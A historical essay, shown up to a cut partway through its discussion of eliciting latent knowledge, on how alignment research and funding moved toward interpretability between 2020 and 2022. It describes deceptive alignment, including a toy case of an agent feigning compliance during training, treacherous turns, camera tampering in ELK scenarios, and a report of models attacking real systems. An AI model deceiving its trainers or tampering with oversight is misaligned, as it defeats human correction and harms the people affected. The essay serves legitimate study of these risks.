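# The shift of alignment funding and researchers toward interpretability, 2020–2022

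## What interpretability is and where alignment research stood in 2020

Between 2020 and the winter of 2022–23, AI alignment researchers and funding shifted toward interpretability. Alignment research is work on making AI systems try to do what their designers intend. Interpretability research explains a trained neural network's behaviour, here mostly by examining the computation inside it. The shift seems odd because several prominent theorists were asking for alignment methods that would hold up under very pessimistic assumptions about neural networks, and no interpretability method then came close to meeting that standard. Did researchers take up interpretability despite these demands, partly because of them, or for largely unrelated reasons?

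### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its smallest unit, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up. In one common design, it then outputs the sum if positive and zero otherwise. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives the inputs 3 and 4 computes 6 − 4 and outputs 2. If the inputs are 1 and 4, it computes −2 and outputs 0. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. The neurons' outputs, called activations, change with each picture or sentence the network processes. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights.

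Anyone with a copy of a network can print out all of these numbers, but no programmer chose them and they come without labels. An obvious first step is to see which inputs activate each neuron, and this works well for some neurons. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things (Bereska and Gavves, 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*). A single neuron may respond to pictures of both cats and cars, for example, so a list of what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how the network works.

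By 2020 researchers had seen neurons that respond to several unrelated features, the basic properties a network represents. The leading explanation, superposition, was not fully stated until 2022. It holds that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that runs across several neurons. The activations of two neurons, for example, mark a point on a plane. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but five fit if they are spaced 72 degrees apart. Each feature then leaks into its neighbours at about 31% of its strength, the cosine of 72 degrees. This does little harm when two features seldom occur together, and a cut-off at zero can remove much of the leakage. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so the gain in capacity can be enormous in larger networks. Superposition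 also makes a network harder to interpret, because one neuron can help represent many features.

Testing a network means feeding it inputs and judging the outputs, without examining how it produces them. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer the network's weights and activations into algorithms a person can understand, which Bereska and Gavves hope might be as explicit as pseudocode. Much of that work looks for circuits, small groups of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The difference between the two approaches matters most for inputs nobody has tried, because a correct account of the algorithm would imply the output, whereas past tests only support a guess.

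That was an aspiration in 2020. According to *Transparency and AGI safety*, an essay on the circuits work of OpenAI's Clarity team, full success would let engineers read a network's knowledge from its weights, notice that a model meant to run a paperclip factory had been learning about biological weapons, and decide not to deploy it. The essay concedes that the field was nowhere near this.

### The field around 2020

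Very few people worked on alignment in 2020. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) collects earlier estimates of the number doing technical work full-time: about 30 in 2017, about 50 in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021. These are guesses by different people with different definitions of who counts, so they support only a rough range of a few dozen to about a hundred. There were few paid alignment jobs in 2020, and Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, three organisations central to the later history, did not exist until 2021.

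| Employer | Main line of work around 2020 | Spending in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Berkeley | Mathematical theory of agents and decisions, much of it unpublished | $7.5 million |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, University of California, Berkeley | Inferring what people want from how they behave | $1.65 million |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Theory of learning agents, alongside strategy and other global risks | Not public |
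| OpenAI, San Francisco | Training models on human feedback; a small interpretability team | Paid by the company |
| DeepMind, London | Badly specified goals, side effects, incentives to tamper with rewards | Paid by the company |
| Ought, San Francisco | Splitting hard questions into pieces that people can check | $1.2 million |

Open Philanthropy, which advises Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz on their giving, was by far the largest funder outside the companies. It spent roughly $19 million on AI in 2020, including policy work and doctoral fellowships. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools individual donations, gave about $1.5 million that year, around two thirds of it to AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $1.2 million to AI projects in one 2020 round. With so few donors, a change in Open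 Philanthropy's priorities could alter what the whole non-profit side of the field worked on. It had far less influence over OpenAI and DeepMind, which funded their own safety teams.

Much of the work was theoretical. Researchers reasoned, sometimes with proofs, about what a very capable system would do and what might keep it under control. MIRI's work was the most theoretical. Empirical alignment research, which uses experiments on existing models, was concentrated at OpenAI and DeepMind, though both also employed theorists.

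Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020) drew on around 500 articles and linked to more than 300, yet listed interpretability among the areas it barely covered, because Shah had not been following it. Since Shah edited the field's main newsletter, the omission is some evidence that alignment researchers were not then expected to read much about interpretability, but it is weak evidence of how much interpretability work existed. Shah also favoured articles with a conceptual point over papers that mainly improved a measurement, which would make any field look more theoretical than it was.

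Alignment research was already becoming more empirical before the shift toward interpretability. *What just happened?*, a critical retrospective by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, dates a "partial paradigm shift" toward empirical work to around the time of OpenAI's founding in 2015. It describes experiments that started with agents learning simple behaviours in toy environments and moved on to language models.

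### What GPT-3 changed

GPT-3 predicts how a text will continue, and it can pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Researchers choosing a topic could now experiment on a general system with real alignment problems.

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made the case most fully in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), which uses health advice as an example. GPT-3 had been trained on a great deal of text about symptoms and remedies, perhaps enough to give better advice than strangers on Reddit. But when asked a medical question, it would produce whatever a random internet user might have written next. Cotra asked how people who know less medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know that they had.

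Cotra proposed an experiment called "sandwiching", in which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. For example, fluent speakers of English and French train a model to translate. A second team, who know only one of the languages and perhaps have a dictionary, look for a procedure that trains the model equally well. Comparing their model with the fluent speakers' version shows how close they got. Cotra wrote that such work "only became possible to do extremely recently", and mostly inside industry laboratories.

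This argument supported experiments, and only partly supported interpretability. Cotra listed the proposal's advantages over several alternatives, including interpretability. *Transparency and AGI safety* connects interpretability to GPT-3 more closely, and suggests that learning how the model works could help people judge whether text prediction alone might ever lead to general intelligence. A broader motive for both kinds of work was that findings about GPT-3 might carry over to the first very powerful systems if those systems resembled it. McAleese later cited the increasing similarity between current and future systems as one reason to expect the field to keep expanding.

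Researchers outside OpenAI could send prompts to GPT-3 through the company's paid service, but they could not download its weights, which mechanistic research requires. To study a language model's internals, they had to use a smaller model.

Alignment researchers had also helped bring about this turning point. According to *What just happened?*, Dario Amodei, who then led much of OpenAI's safety work, pushed to scale up GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly because he thought alignment research needed stronger models.

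### Passing every test

Some researchers thought it necessary to look inside a model even when it behaved well, because they worried that a dangerous model might behave well too. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) imagines a team testing an AI system in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no damage. The results are excellent and improve as the system gets smarter, so the team lets it out. The system cooperates while it is weak, but once it is strong enough, it begins to pursue its own goals without warning, which Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". The good test results were no evidence of safety, because a system waiting to act on its own goals would produce them too.

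*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) described how ordinary machine learning might produce a model that pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Training selects a model for scoring well on the designers' objective. If the model itself searches for ways to reach a goal, that goal may differ from the designers' objective, because other goals can lead to the same scores. In deceptive alignment, the model behaves well during training and testing in order to pursue other goals later.

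Their example is a three-by-three grid. The designers want an agent to reach corner A, but the agent's own goal is corner B. The agent makes five runs. After each of the first two, the training process corrects the agent if it did not go to A, and a corrected agent always goes to A from then on. Nothing changes the agent during the last three runs. Suppose the agent knows all this and wants to reach B as often as possible. If it goes to B on the first run, it gets there only once, because it is then corrected. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it avoids correction and can reach B on all three remaining runs.

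More training runs of the same kind wouldn't help. With *m* runs after training, pretending gets the agent to B *m* times and not pretending gets it there once, so pretending is the better strategy whenever *m* is more than one, however long training lasted. Until training ends, the deceptive agent also behaves exactly like an agent that really aims for A, and differs from it only internally.

The example shows that deception can be the better strategy by assuming all the conditions that make it so. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions: the model's goal must extend beyond the next update to its weights, the model must understand what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. They called deceptive alignment hypothetical and said it was unclear when training would favour goals that extend beyond the next update. They considered choosing between models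 by their internal workings but judged this infeasible, mainly because existing transparency methods were too limited. They warned that even with better methods, the training process might have to be better at finding problems than the model is at hiding them.

Interpretability is also better suited to detecting some treacherous turns than others. In one of Bostrom's cases, the system's goal is to make its sponsor happy, and at first it pursues this by being helpful. It later becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. Someone who inspected the system before that point would find no hidden plan, because the system would not yet have formed one.

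The worst-case standard requires an alignment method to work whatever the unknown facts about neural networks turn out to be. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguished several reasons for such pessimism, which people often confuse. One is that a method that works under the worst assumptions will also work in easier conditions. Cryptographers design ciphers this way, assuming that an eavesdropper reads every message even though they don't believe this is usually true. Another is that a misaligned AI system would be a real adversary. It would look for any gap its overseers had left, so closing most of the gaps achieves little.

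Shlegeris adds that the training process is not an adversary. If half the models that training might produce were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about half. Someone who appeals to deceptive alignment therefore can't just show that deceptive models are possible. They also have to argue about how common such models would be, unless they want, as a cryptographer would, a method that works however common they are.

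The standard gave researchers a reason to look inside models, since behaviour alone cannot expose a deceptive one. It also meant that a tool for reading networks would fall short if it worked only on those whose features happened to match human concepts. Shlegeris notes that some researchers adopted an even more pessimistic assumption. When designing certain forms of adversarial training, which involve finding inputs that make a model fail and training the model on them, they assumed they would have no interpretability tools at all. They expected such tools to exist but wanted a method that could work without them.

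### Three meanings of "shift"

A shift in alignment research toward interpretability can mean at least three things: more people worked on interpretability, its share of the field grew, or researchers left other alignment work to take it up.

The number of interpretability researchers, their share of the field, and the number of people who switch to interpretability can change by very different amounts. Suppose, for example, that a field of 50 people with five in interpretability grows to 300 with 30 in interpretability. The number has risen sixfold, but the share is still 10%. If 60 of the 250 newcomers had worked on interpretability instead, the share would have risen to about 22% without anyone changing topic. If the field had stayed at 50 and five theorists had switched to interpretability, the share would have doubled with only five more people working on the subject. The same distinctions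 apply to grants, where a funder can spend more on interpretability because it is spending more on everything.

The first version can be supported with a headcount, the second also needs a count of the whole field, and the third requires evidence about particular people's careers. The role that worst-case criticism could have played also depends on the version. A theorist's objections might persuade an established researcher to change direction, but a newcomer choosing a first project in 2022 may never have heard them, and may have gone where there was a course, a mentor or a salary.

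## OpenAI's interpretability team and the founding of Anthropic

Much of the interpretability work that attracted alignment researchers after 2020 came from one small group, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Its leader, Chris Olah, had spent four years at Google Brain building tools to visualise neural networks, and had helped found *Distill*, an online journal for clear explanations of machine learning. At OpenAI, Olah led the Clarity team, which in March 2020 began the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in *Distill* that ran until April 2021.

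In their introduction to the thread in Distill, the team proposed studying InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, by hand, trying to understand each neuron and its connections. The network has around 10,000 neurons, which the team considered a large number but manageable for a group effort.

### The car detector

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues opened the Circuits thread with three claims they called speculative: neural networks contain features people can understand, the weights between those features form circuits people can also understand, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

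One of their circuits detects cars. A neuron midway through InceptionV1 takes input from a small patch of the image through neurons in the previous layer, some of which respond to windows and others to wheels. Its weights from the window detectors are positive at the top of the patch, and its weights from the wheel detectors are positive at the bottom.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the neuron gives a window a weight of +1 in the top half of an image and −1 in the bottom half, and gives a wheel the reverse. A photograph of a car produces a window signal of 3 at the top and a wheel signal of 4 at the bottom, so the neuron outputs 3 + 4 = 7. Turning the photograph upside down swaps the positions of the two signals, so the sum is −7 and the neuron outputs 0. A person can therefore read the weights as a rule that windows above wheels suggest a car.

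Nobody could work out that rule from the weights alone, because a weight of +1 between two neurons can't be interpreted until someone knows that one detects windows and the other detects cars. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides for a talk about the work, Olah divided reverse engineering into "two not at all easy steps": understanding all the neurons correctly, and then understanding the weights that connect them.

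A plausible explanation of what a neuron does can still be wrong. The team most thoroughly tested its explanation of curve detectors, a simpler family of neurons. They generated images that made a neuron respond as strongly as possible, and got curves. When they rotated pictures of curves, one neuron's response faded as the response of the neuron tuned to the next angle grew. They also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of the algorithm, and the result behaved much like the original. These tests are strong evidence that the neurons detect curves but, as Olah and colleagues acknowledged, they don't rule out that the neurons also respond to something else in rare cases. The circuit also contained many small weights whose role the team did not understand.

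The team had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim, that the same circuits recur across networks. It had seen curve detectors in several vision models but had not compared models systematically.

The car circuit also exposed the main obstacle. In the layer after the car detector, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature across several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than reserving a neuron for cars. Olah and colleagues named this superposition. It makes circuits harder to read because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relationships.

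Scale was also a problem. In a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood was about 50,000 parameters. GPT-3 is 3.5 million times as large. He was still optimistic, partly because patterns recur inside a network, so understanding one can explain many others, and partly because society might pay for a great deal of human labour if the stakes were high enough.

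### Olah's case for interpretability

In November 2019, Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which explained why Olah, who was worried about advanced AI, would spend years on dog and car detectors. Olah commented under the post that it was "a pretty accurate description" of his views.

Olah put auditing first: developers would inspect what a system had learned before releasing it, and if they found something dangerous, throw it away and try again. The Clarity team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another must find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

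Olah also hoped that understanding models would change how engineers build AI. Someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood may not realise that a larger bridge needs a structural analysis. In the same way, engineers might become alarmed by the parts of a model they didn't understand only after they had understood some of it. People could also use interpretability in training, rewarding a model for how it reached an answer, much as teachers ask students to show their work. Olah and coauthors had already warned that a model trained this way may learn to look right in the interface while doing something else.

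The most distant hope was "microscope AI". Developers would train a model to predict data, never let it act, and learn from the knowledge inside it. Olah's example was Google Translate, which people could study to learn what it has picked up about language instead of only using its translations. He thought such systems would probably lose out to AI agents, and put most of his hope in the other uses of interpretability.

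All of this depended on how much of a network people could understand. Olah thought it possible in principle to turn a whole network into code that people could read, even if the code were as long as the core of the Linux operating system. Gabriel Goh of the Clarity team wrote under the post that success would mean a readable network that could replace the original with no effect on its final accuracy. The team did not want readable approximations. But Goh's criterion falls short of the worst-case standard, because two networks can be equally accurate on a set of test photographs and still behave differently on a rare input, and deception would require only a few such inputs.

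Olah expected models to become easier to interpret for a while as they improved. In his view, very simple models are easy to understand, and somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to form proper concepts. Stronger models form clearer concepts, but at some point beyond human ability those concepts become alien. His evidence was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker vision model, but a comparison of two vision models gives little support for a forecast about superhuman systems. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, objected that a network may use familiar concepts that are still hard to recover from its wiring, as neuroscientists find with human brains. Filan also did not expect the Clarity team's manual inspection of neurons and weights to scale.

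Hubinger's account bears on whether worst-case criticism helped cause the shift. Olah's argument for auditing depended on the model not trying to deceive the tools, so it did not address the case that most troubled the worst-case theorists. In the 2021 interview Olah said that theorising about safety in advance can "really easily lead you astray". The best outcome, he said, would be to understand a powerful system completely. Failing that, researchers might understand one aspect of it, such as whether it is manipulating someone, or at least catch problems some of the time. Olah thought even this last outcome was worth having, although it would not meet the worst-case standard.

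Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018, and credited the ideas that seemed new to alignment researchers to a separate community around *Distill*. To attract more people, Olah stressed that interpretability needed little computing power, offered plenty of easy discoveries, and suited researchers who cared about traditional scientific virtues. Neuroscientists and systems biologists could bring skills they already had. These reasons could persuade researchers who had never heard of deceptive alignment.

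### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Olah left OpenAI in December 2020. Early in 2021 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and Daniela Amodei, its vice-president of safety and policy, founded Anthropic, and Olah joined them. Reports differ on how many others came from OpenAI. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported at least nine, and Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) reported around 12. *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) traced the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in it.

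The interpretability researchers who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic continued the same kind of work, so the move did not add to the number of researchers in the field. But Amodei recalled in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic's founders made interpretability a central part of the company's direction and turned it from vision models to language models. Anthropic trained its own language models, so Olah's team could examine their weights, which researchers outside OpenAI could not do with GPT-3.

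The team also influenced work elsewhere. Olah wrote text for Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for interpretability proposals, and Anthropic shared unpublished work with Redwood Research.

### Two funding rounds and FTX

Some of Anthropic's investors also funded non-profit alignment research. Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, of $124 million, on 28 May 2021. Jaan Tallinn led it, and Dustin Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt took part. In April 2022 Anthropic announced a second round of $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led that round, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested.

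Most of the second round seems to have come from FTX. ABI's *FTX Gets Bankruptcy Court Approval to Sell Shares in AI Startup Anthropic* put the exchange's investment at $500 million and dated it to 2021, but that sum is too large to have been part of the $124 million round.

FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda, filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 after misusing customers' money, as Fortune (2024) reported. Anthropic kept the $500 million, and the shares FTX had bought with it passed to the bankruptcy estate. The estate sold them to other investors in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026).

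FTX's bankruptcy directly hurt independent researchers and non-profits that depended on its philanthropy, while the largest interpretability team kept its money. The FTX Future Fund had started making grants in early 2022, including for AI safety. Its staff resigned in the week of the collapse and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

Anthropic raised $704 million in the two rounds, but it was building large language models, and most of its plans for the money had purposes other than interpretability. In the first announcement, it promised "computationally-intensive research" on systems that would be steerable and robust as well as interpretable. In the second, it said the money was mainly for large-scale experimental infrastructure, and it described work on training models with human feedback, on how their abilities change with size,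 and on policy. Anthropic did not give a budget for interpretability in either announcement.

Guessing what share of the total went to interpretability would not help much, because the guess would determine the size of the shift. A tenth would be about $70 million, more than three times what Open Philanthropy spent on all its AI work in 2020, while 1% would be $7 million. The investors were also buying part of a company, and their reasons may have had nothing to do with interpretability.

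### Copying a pattern

In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues published the team's first major result on language models, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The paper studied very small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Its attention heads copy information from the lists of earlier tokens to those of later ones. The paper showed that the arithmetic in each head splits into two parts that can be studied separately. One part determines which earlier tokens the head draws on, and the other determines what it copies from them.

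"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" studied transformers with at most two attention layers and no layers of neurons. In the two-layer models, it identified a circuit that continues repeated patterns, so that given the sequence A B A, the circuit predicts B.

Suppose a text contains "Ada Quimble" and later "Ada" again. In the first layer, a head copies information from each token to the next, so the list of numbers for "Quimble" records that "Ada" came just before it. At the second "Ada", a head in the second layer, called an induction head, uses that record to give most weight to "Quimble" and raises the probability that "Quimble" comes next.

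The circuit needs both layers because the second head uses the first head's output. A one-layer model of this kind can learn which names often go together in its training data, but it has no general way to complete a pair that wasn't in that data. The induction head can do this because its rule doesn't depend on what A and B are.

In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might explain much of how language models learn from their prompts, the ability that had made GPT-3 so striking. They measured this ability by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. Early in training, the gap widens abruptly, at the same time as induction heads form. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, show no such jump. When the researchers changed the design so that a single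 layer could form them, the jump appeared there too.

That experiment is good evidence of cause and effect in small models. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the two changes happened together, and induction heads may be only part of the explanation. Still, the work identified a circuit connected to an important ability of real language models, and it required far less computing power than training a large model. It was a far more attractive example than a car detector for someone choosing a research topic in 2022.

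### The problem of superposition

The team still could not interpret most of a language model. According to Amodei, it quickly found some neurons that stood for a single word or concept, but the vast majority were an "incoherent pastiche" of many. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah recalls that the team had no way to extract features when it wrote *A Mathematical Framework*. It could describe attention heads by what they copied, but it needed another method to interpret the neurons.

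In *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues built networks small enough to show the problem in full. One network compresses five features into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct all five from them. If *x* is the list of features and *W* the table of weights, the two numbers are *Wx*, and the reconstruction is ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*). Here *W*ᵀ is *W* with its rows and columns swapped, *b* is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalizes errors on some features more than others, which helps determine which features the network keeps.

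The network stored more features when each was active less often, even though they interfered with one another. When all five were always present, it kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spaced 72 degrees apart.

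The demonstration used artificial networks whose features the researchers had chosen themselves, so it did not prove that large language models work the same way. It turned a vague complaint about messy neurons into the specific problem of finding the directions that represent single features when there are more features than neurons. It also gave researchers reason to expect that larger efforts to label neurons one at a time would fail.

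### How big was the team?

Anthropic did not publish a headcount for interpretability, so author lists are the most accessible measure. The Circuits thread credits nine people in all. *Zoom In* has six authors, as does *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), one of the later articles. *A Mathematical Framework* has 25 authors, the induction heads paper has 26, and *Toy Models* has 16.

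These figures probably don't reflect the team's size, since they would mean that it quadrupled on moving to Anthropic and then shrank by more than a third within six months. The whole company had around 40 people in April 2022, so 26 authors would be nearly two thirds of it. The lists include Dario Amodei, who was running the company, and people who built the systems on which the experiments ran. *Toy Models* also has an author from Harvard, Martin Wattenberg. Even for *Zoom In*, the statement of contributions credits Michael Petrov and Shan Carter only with infrastructure.

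Author counts therefore give an approximate upper limit on how many people at Anthropic worked mainly on interpretability in 2022, but they don't show how much time each person spent on it. The counts are consistent with a core team of about five to fifteen people and can't be used to estimate how fast the team grew.

OpenAI continued to work on interpretability after Olah left. Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, both of the Clarity team, stayed, and the Circuits thread continued for several months. In May 2023 they and other OpenAI researchers published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used GPT-4 to write and score descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2. Most of the descriptions scored poorly. In 2025 Amodei described OpenAI as having "some interpretability efforts" and urged it to invest more, though he runs a competitor. The departures probably weakened OpenAI's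 team in 2021 and 2022, so Anthropic's new researchers were not all a gain for the field.

### Understanding whole models

Amodei recalled that superposition blocked progress for a while, until Anthropic and others found that sparse autoencoders could help. These are separate networks trained to describe a model's activations using only a few features at a time. The team used them to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of the total.

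Researchers also returned to studying circuits. When a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they could trace how it activated a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. But they had to trace such circuits by hand and had found only a small number of the millions that Amodei expected. Amodei nevertheless bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would work like an "MRI for AI", a scan that reliably diagnoses problems even in very advanced systems. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

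That target was already less ambitious than a readable copy of the whole network, and the team has since moved further from the original aim. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's team had historically aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models", but that over the past year it had shifted substantially toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, in December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems they could solve directly.

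Lindsey gave practical reasons. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Claude and other models had also misbehaved, including by attacking real people's computer systems, and investigators wanted to know what a model had been computing when it acted. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't express and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

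Auditing, which Olah ranked first among the uses of interpretability in 2019, has outlasted the plan to decompile whole networks. Amodei's essay describes an experiment similar to the old auditing game, in which one team planted a flaw in a language model and several others tried to find it. Some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools. But they were looking for one planted flaw, and a worst-case theorist would also want to know about flaws that nobody planted.

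## Paul Christiano's worst-case method and the demand to look inside models

Paul Christiano was a leading advocate of the worst-case standard, the strictest in the field, and worked it out in more detail than anyone else in these years. After a PhD in learning theory he went to OpenAI, where he came to run the team that worked on aligning language models. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit for theoretical research. He was also a technical adviser to the field's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, a role Filan mentioned when introducing him in an interview.

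### Propose and break

In *My research methodology* (March 2021), Christiano called an AI system "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He wanted a training method that would prevent this, meet the worst-case standard and still compete with ordinary training on cost. He would propose a method, try to imagine a plausible world in which it produced an egregiously misaligned system, and revise or drop the method if he succeeded. One believable story was enough to rule a method out, even if the story was unlikely.

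Christiano's first example is a system that learns from human feedback. A model predicts what a set of cameras will show after each possible action. People score the predicted videos, and the system picks actions whose videos would score well. In his failure story, the model understands the world better than the people do, and the system finds a plan to quietly take control of the cameras and show fake footage. The footage can look better than any real outcome, so the system chooses that plan. Christiano didn't know whether or when this would happen, but he kept looking because he found nothing in the story that contradicted what he knew about the world.

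He then considered searching only for models of the world that people can understand, and keeping the one that best helps them predict the video. He imagined a counterexample in which a system predicts everything by simulating atoms. People would need all the facts about atoms to match its predictions. Adding facts about how atoms make up computers and human beings would complicate their model without improving its predictions, so the search would leave those facts out. People could then predict the video but still couldn't tell whether someone had hacked the camera.

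This story was inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. But the problem came back when Christiano changed the story to give the system a model only somewhat lower-level than the human one, or one that was simpler and alien. He allows very strange stories and rejects one only when it contradicts itself or an assumption about reality that he is willing to rely on.

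Many people told Christiano that no method could pass such a test. He put the chance of finding one that did at 25–50%, and admitted that this estimate came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". He also argued that in theoretical computer science, researchers surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't. The comparison is weakened by a difference Christiano acknowledged: computer scientists usually work with exact definitions, and nobody has defined a "plausible story".

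Christiano didn't want the rest of the field to wait for his theoretical work before doing experiments, on interpretability or anything else. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. Even if he found a good method on paper, he expected the practical work to outweigh the theory by orders of magnitude.

Christiano thanks Cotra, Nick Beckstead and Jared Kaplan in the post for comments on a draft. Beckstead helped run Open Philanthropy's call for interpretability proposals later that year, and Kaplan co-founded Anthropic. So at least two people close to the later growth of interpretability knew Christiano's argument early, but we can't tell from the acknowledgement whether the argument influenced what they funded or built.

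### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), ARC's first technical report, turned the camera story into a single research problem. An AI system guards a diamond by operating a vault with locks, sensors and other machinery. Its predictor uses the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions to predict the footage that would follow. The system searches for actions that lead to footage people like.

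People can judge the footage but can't follow most of the actions. Some of these might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, even though nothing on screen reveals it. Getting this latent knowledge out of the predictor is the problem called ELK, short for "eliciting latent knowledge."

The obvious approach is to attach a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter uses the predictor's internal activations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Engineers train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

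Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator finds the predictor's own representation of the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Used in training? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
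|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty pedestal | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage | A diamond | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters get a perfect score in training. Adding cases like the one with faked footage would make things worse, because people would label them "yes" and training would penalize the truthful reporter. Any labelling mistake gives the human simulator an advantage, since it can learn to make the same mistake.

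Christiano and Xu, with Cotra, then tried to find better labels. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and afterwards say what had happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but the people watching check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and conclude that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates those viewers now gives a wrong answer in training. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all 100, still gets a perfect score. It will fail later, when the AI system uses a weakness that depends on physics no human knows.

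AI assistants could teach people more physics. But in the worst case, training a network to use a piece of knowledge takes far less compute than training another one to explain it, so people never catch up with a practical amount of compute. Better labels reduce the number of cases in which the reporter can mislead people, but some remain.

### From identical answers to inspection

Christiano and colleagues concluded that using information beyond a reporter's behaviour "seems necessary". Their argument has five steps:

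1. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer to every question that people can label correctly.
2. Training scores a reporter only by comparing its answers with people's labels.
3. The scores therefore give training no reason to prefer the direct translator.
4. The two reporters differ in how they arrive at their answers.
5. A method that reliably selects the direct translator must therefore use information about how a reporter arrives at its answers.

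The first two steps leave out some evidence from behaviour, because people can also compare a reporter's answers across many cases and look for odd patterns. Suppose that some unusual memory access often corrupts the camera. When this access occurs, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a successful defence of the diamond, so the diamond will look safe about half the time. A person who doesn't know what the memory access does would give each explanation 1%, and so would find them equally likely after seeing a safe-looking diamond.

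The human simulator follows the person's reasoning, so it reports tampering in 25% of cases and a successful defence in 25%. If the two reports were independent, it would give both in about 6% of cases, but it does so in only 0.5%. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a successful defence in 1% and both in about 0.5%, as independence would predict. People could therefore find a suspicious pattern in the simulator's answers without examining its internals. Christiano and colleagues suspected that a bad reporter could learn to fake the right pattern, but they were far from sure that it could always do so with little computation.

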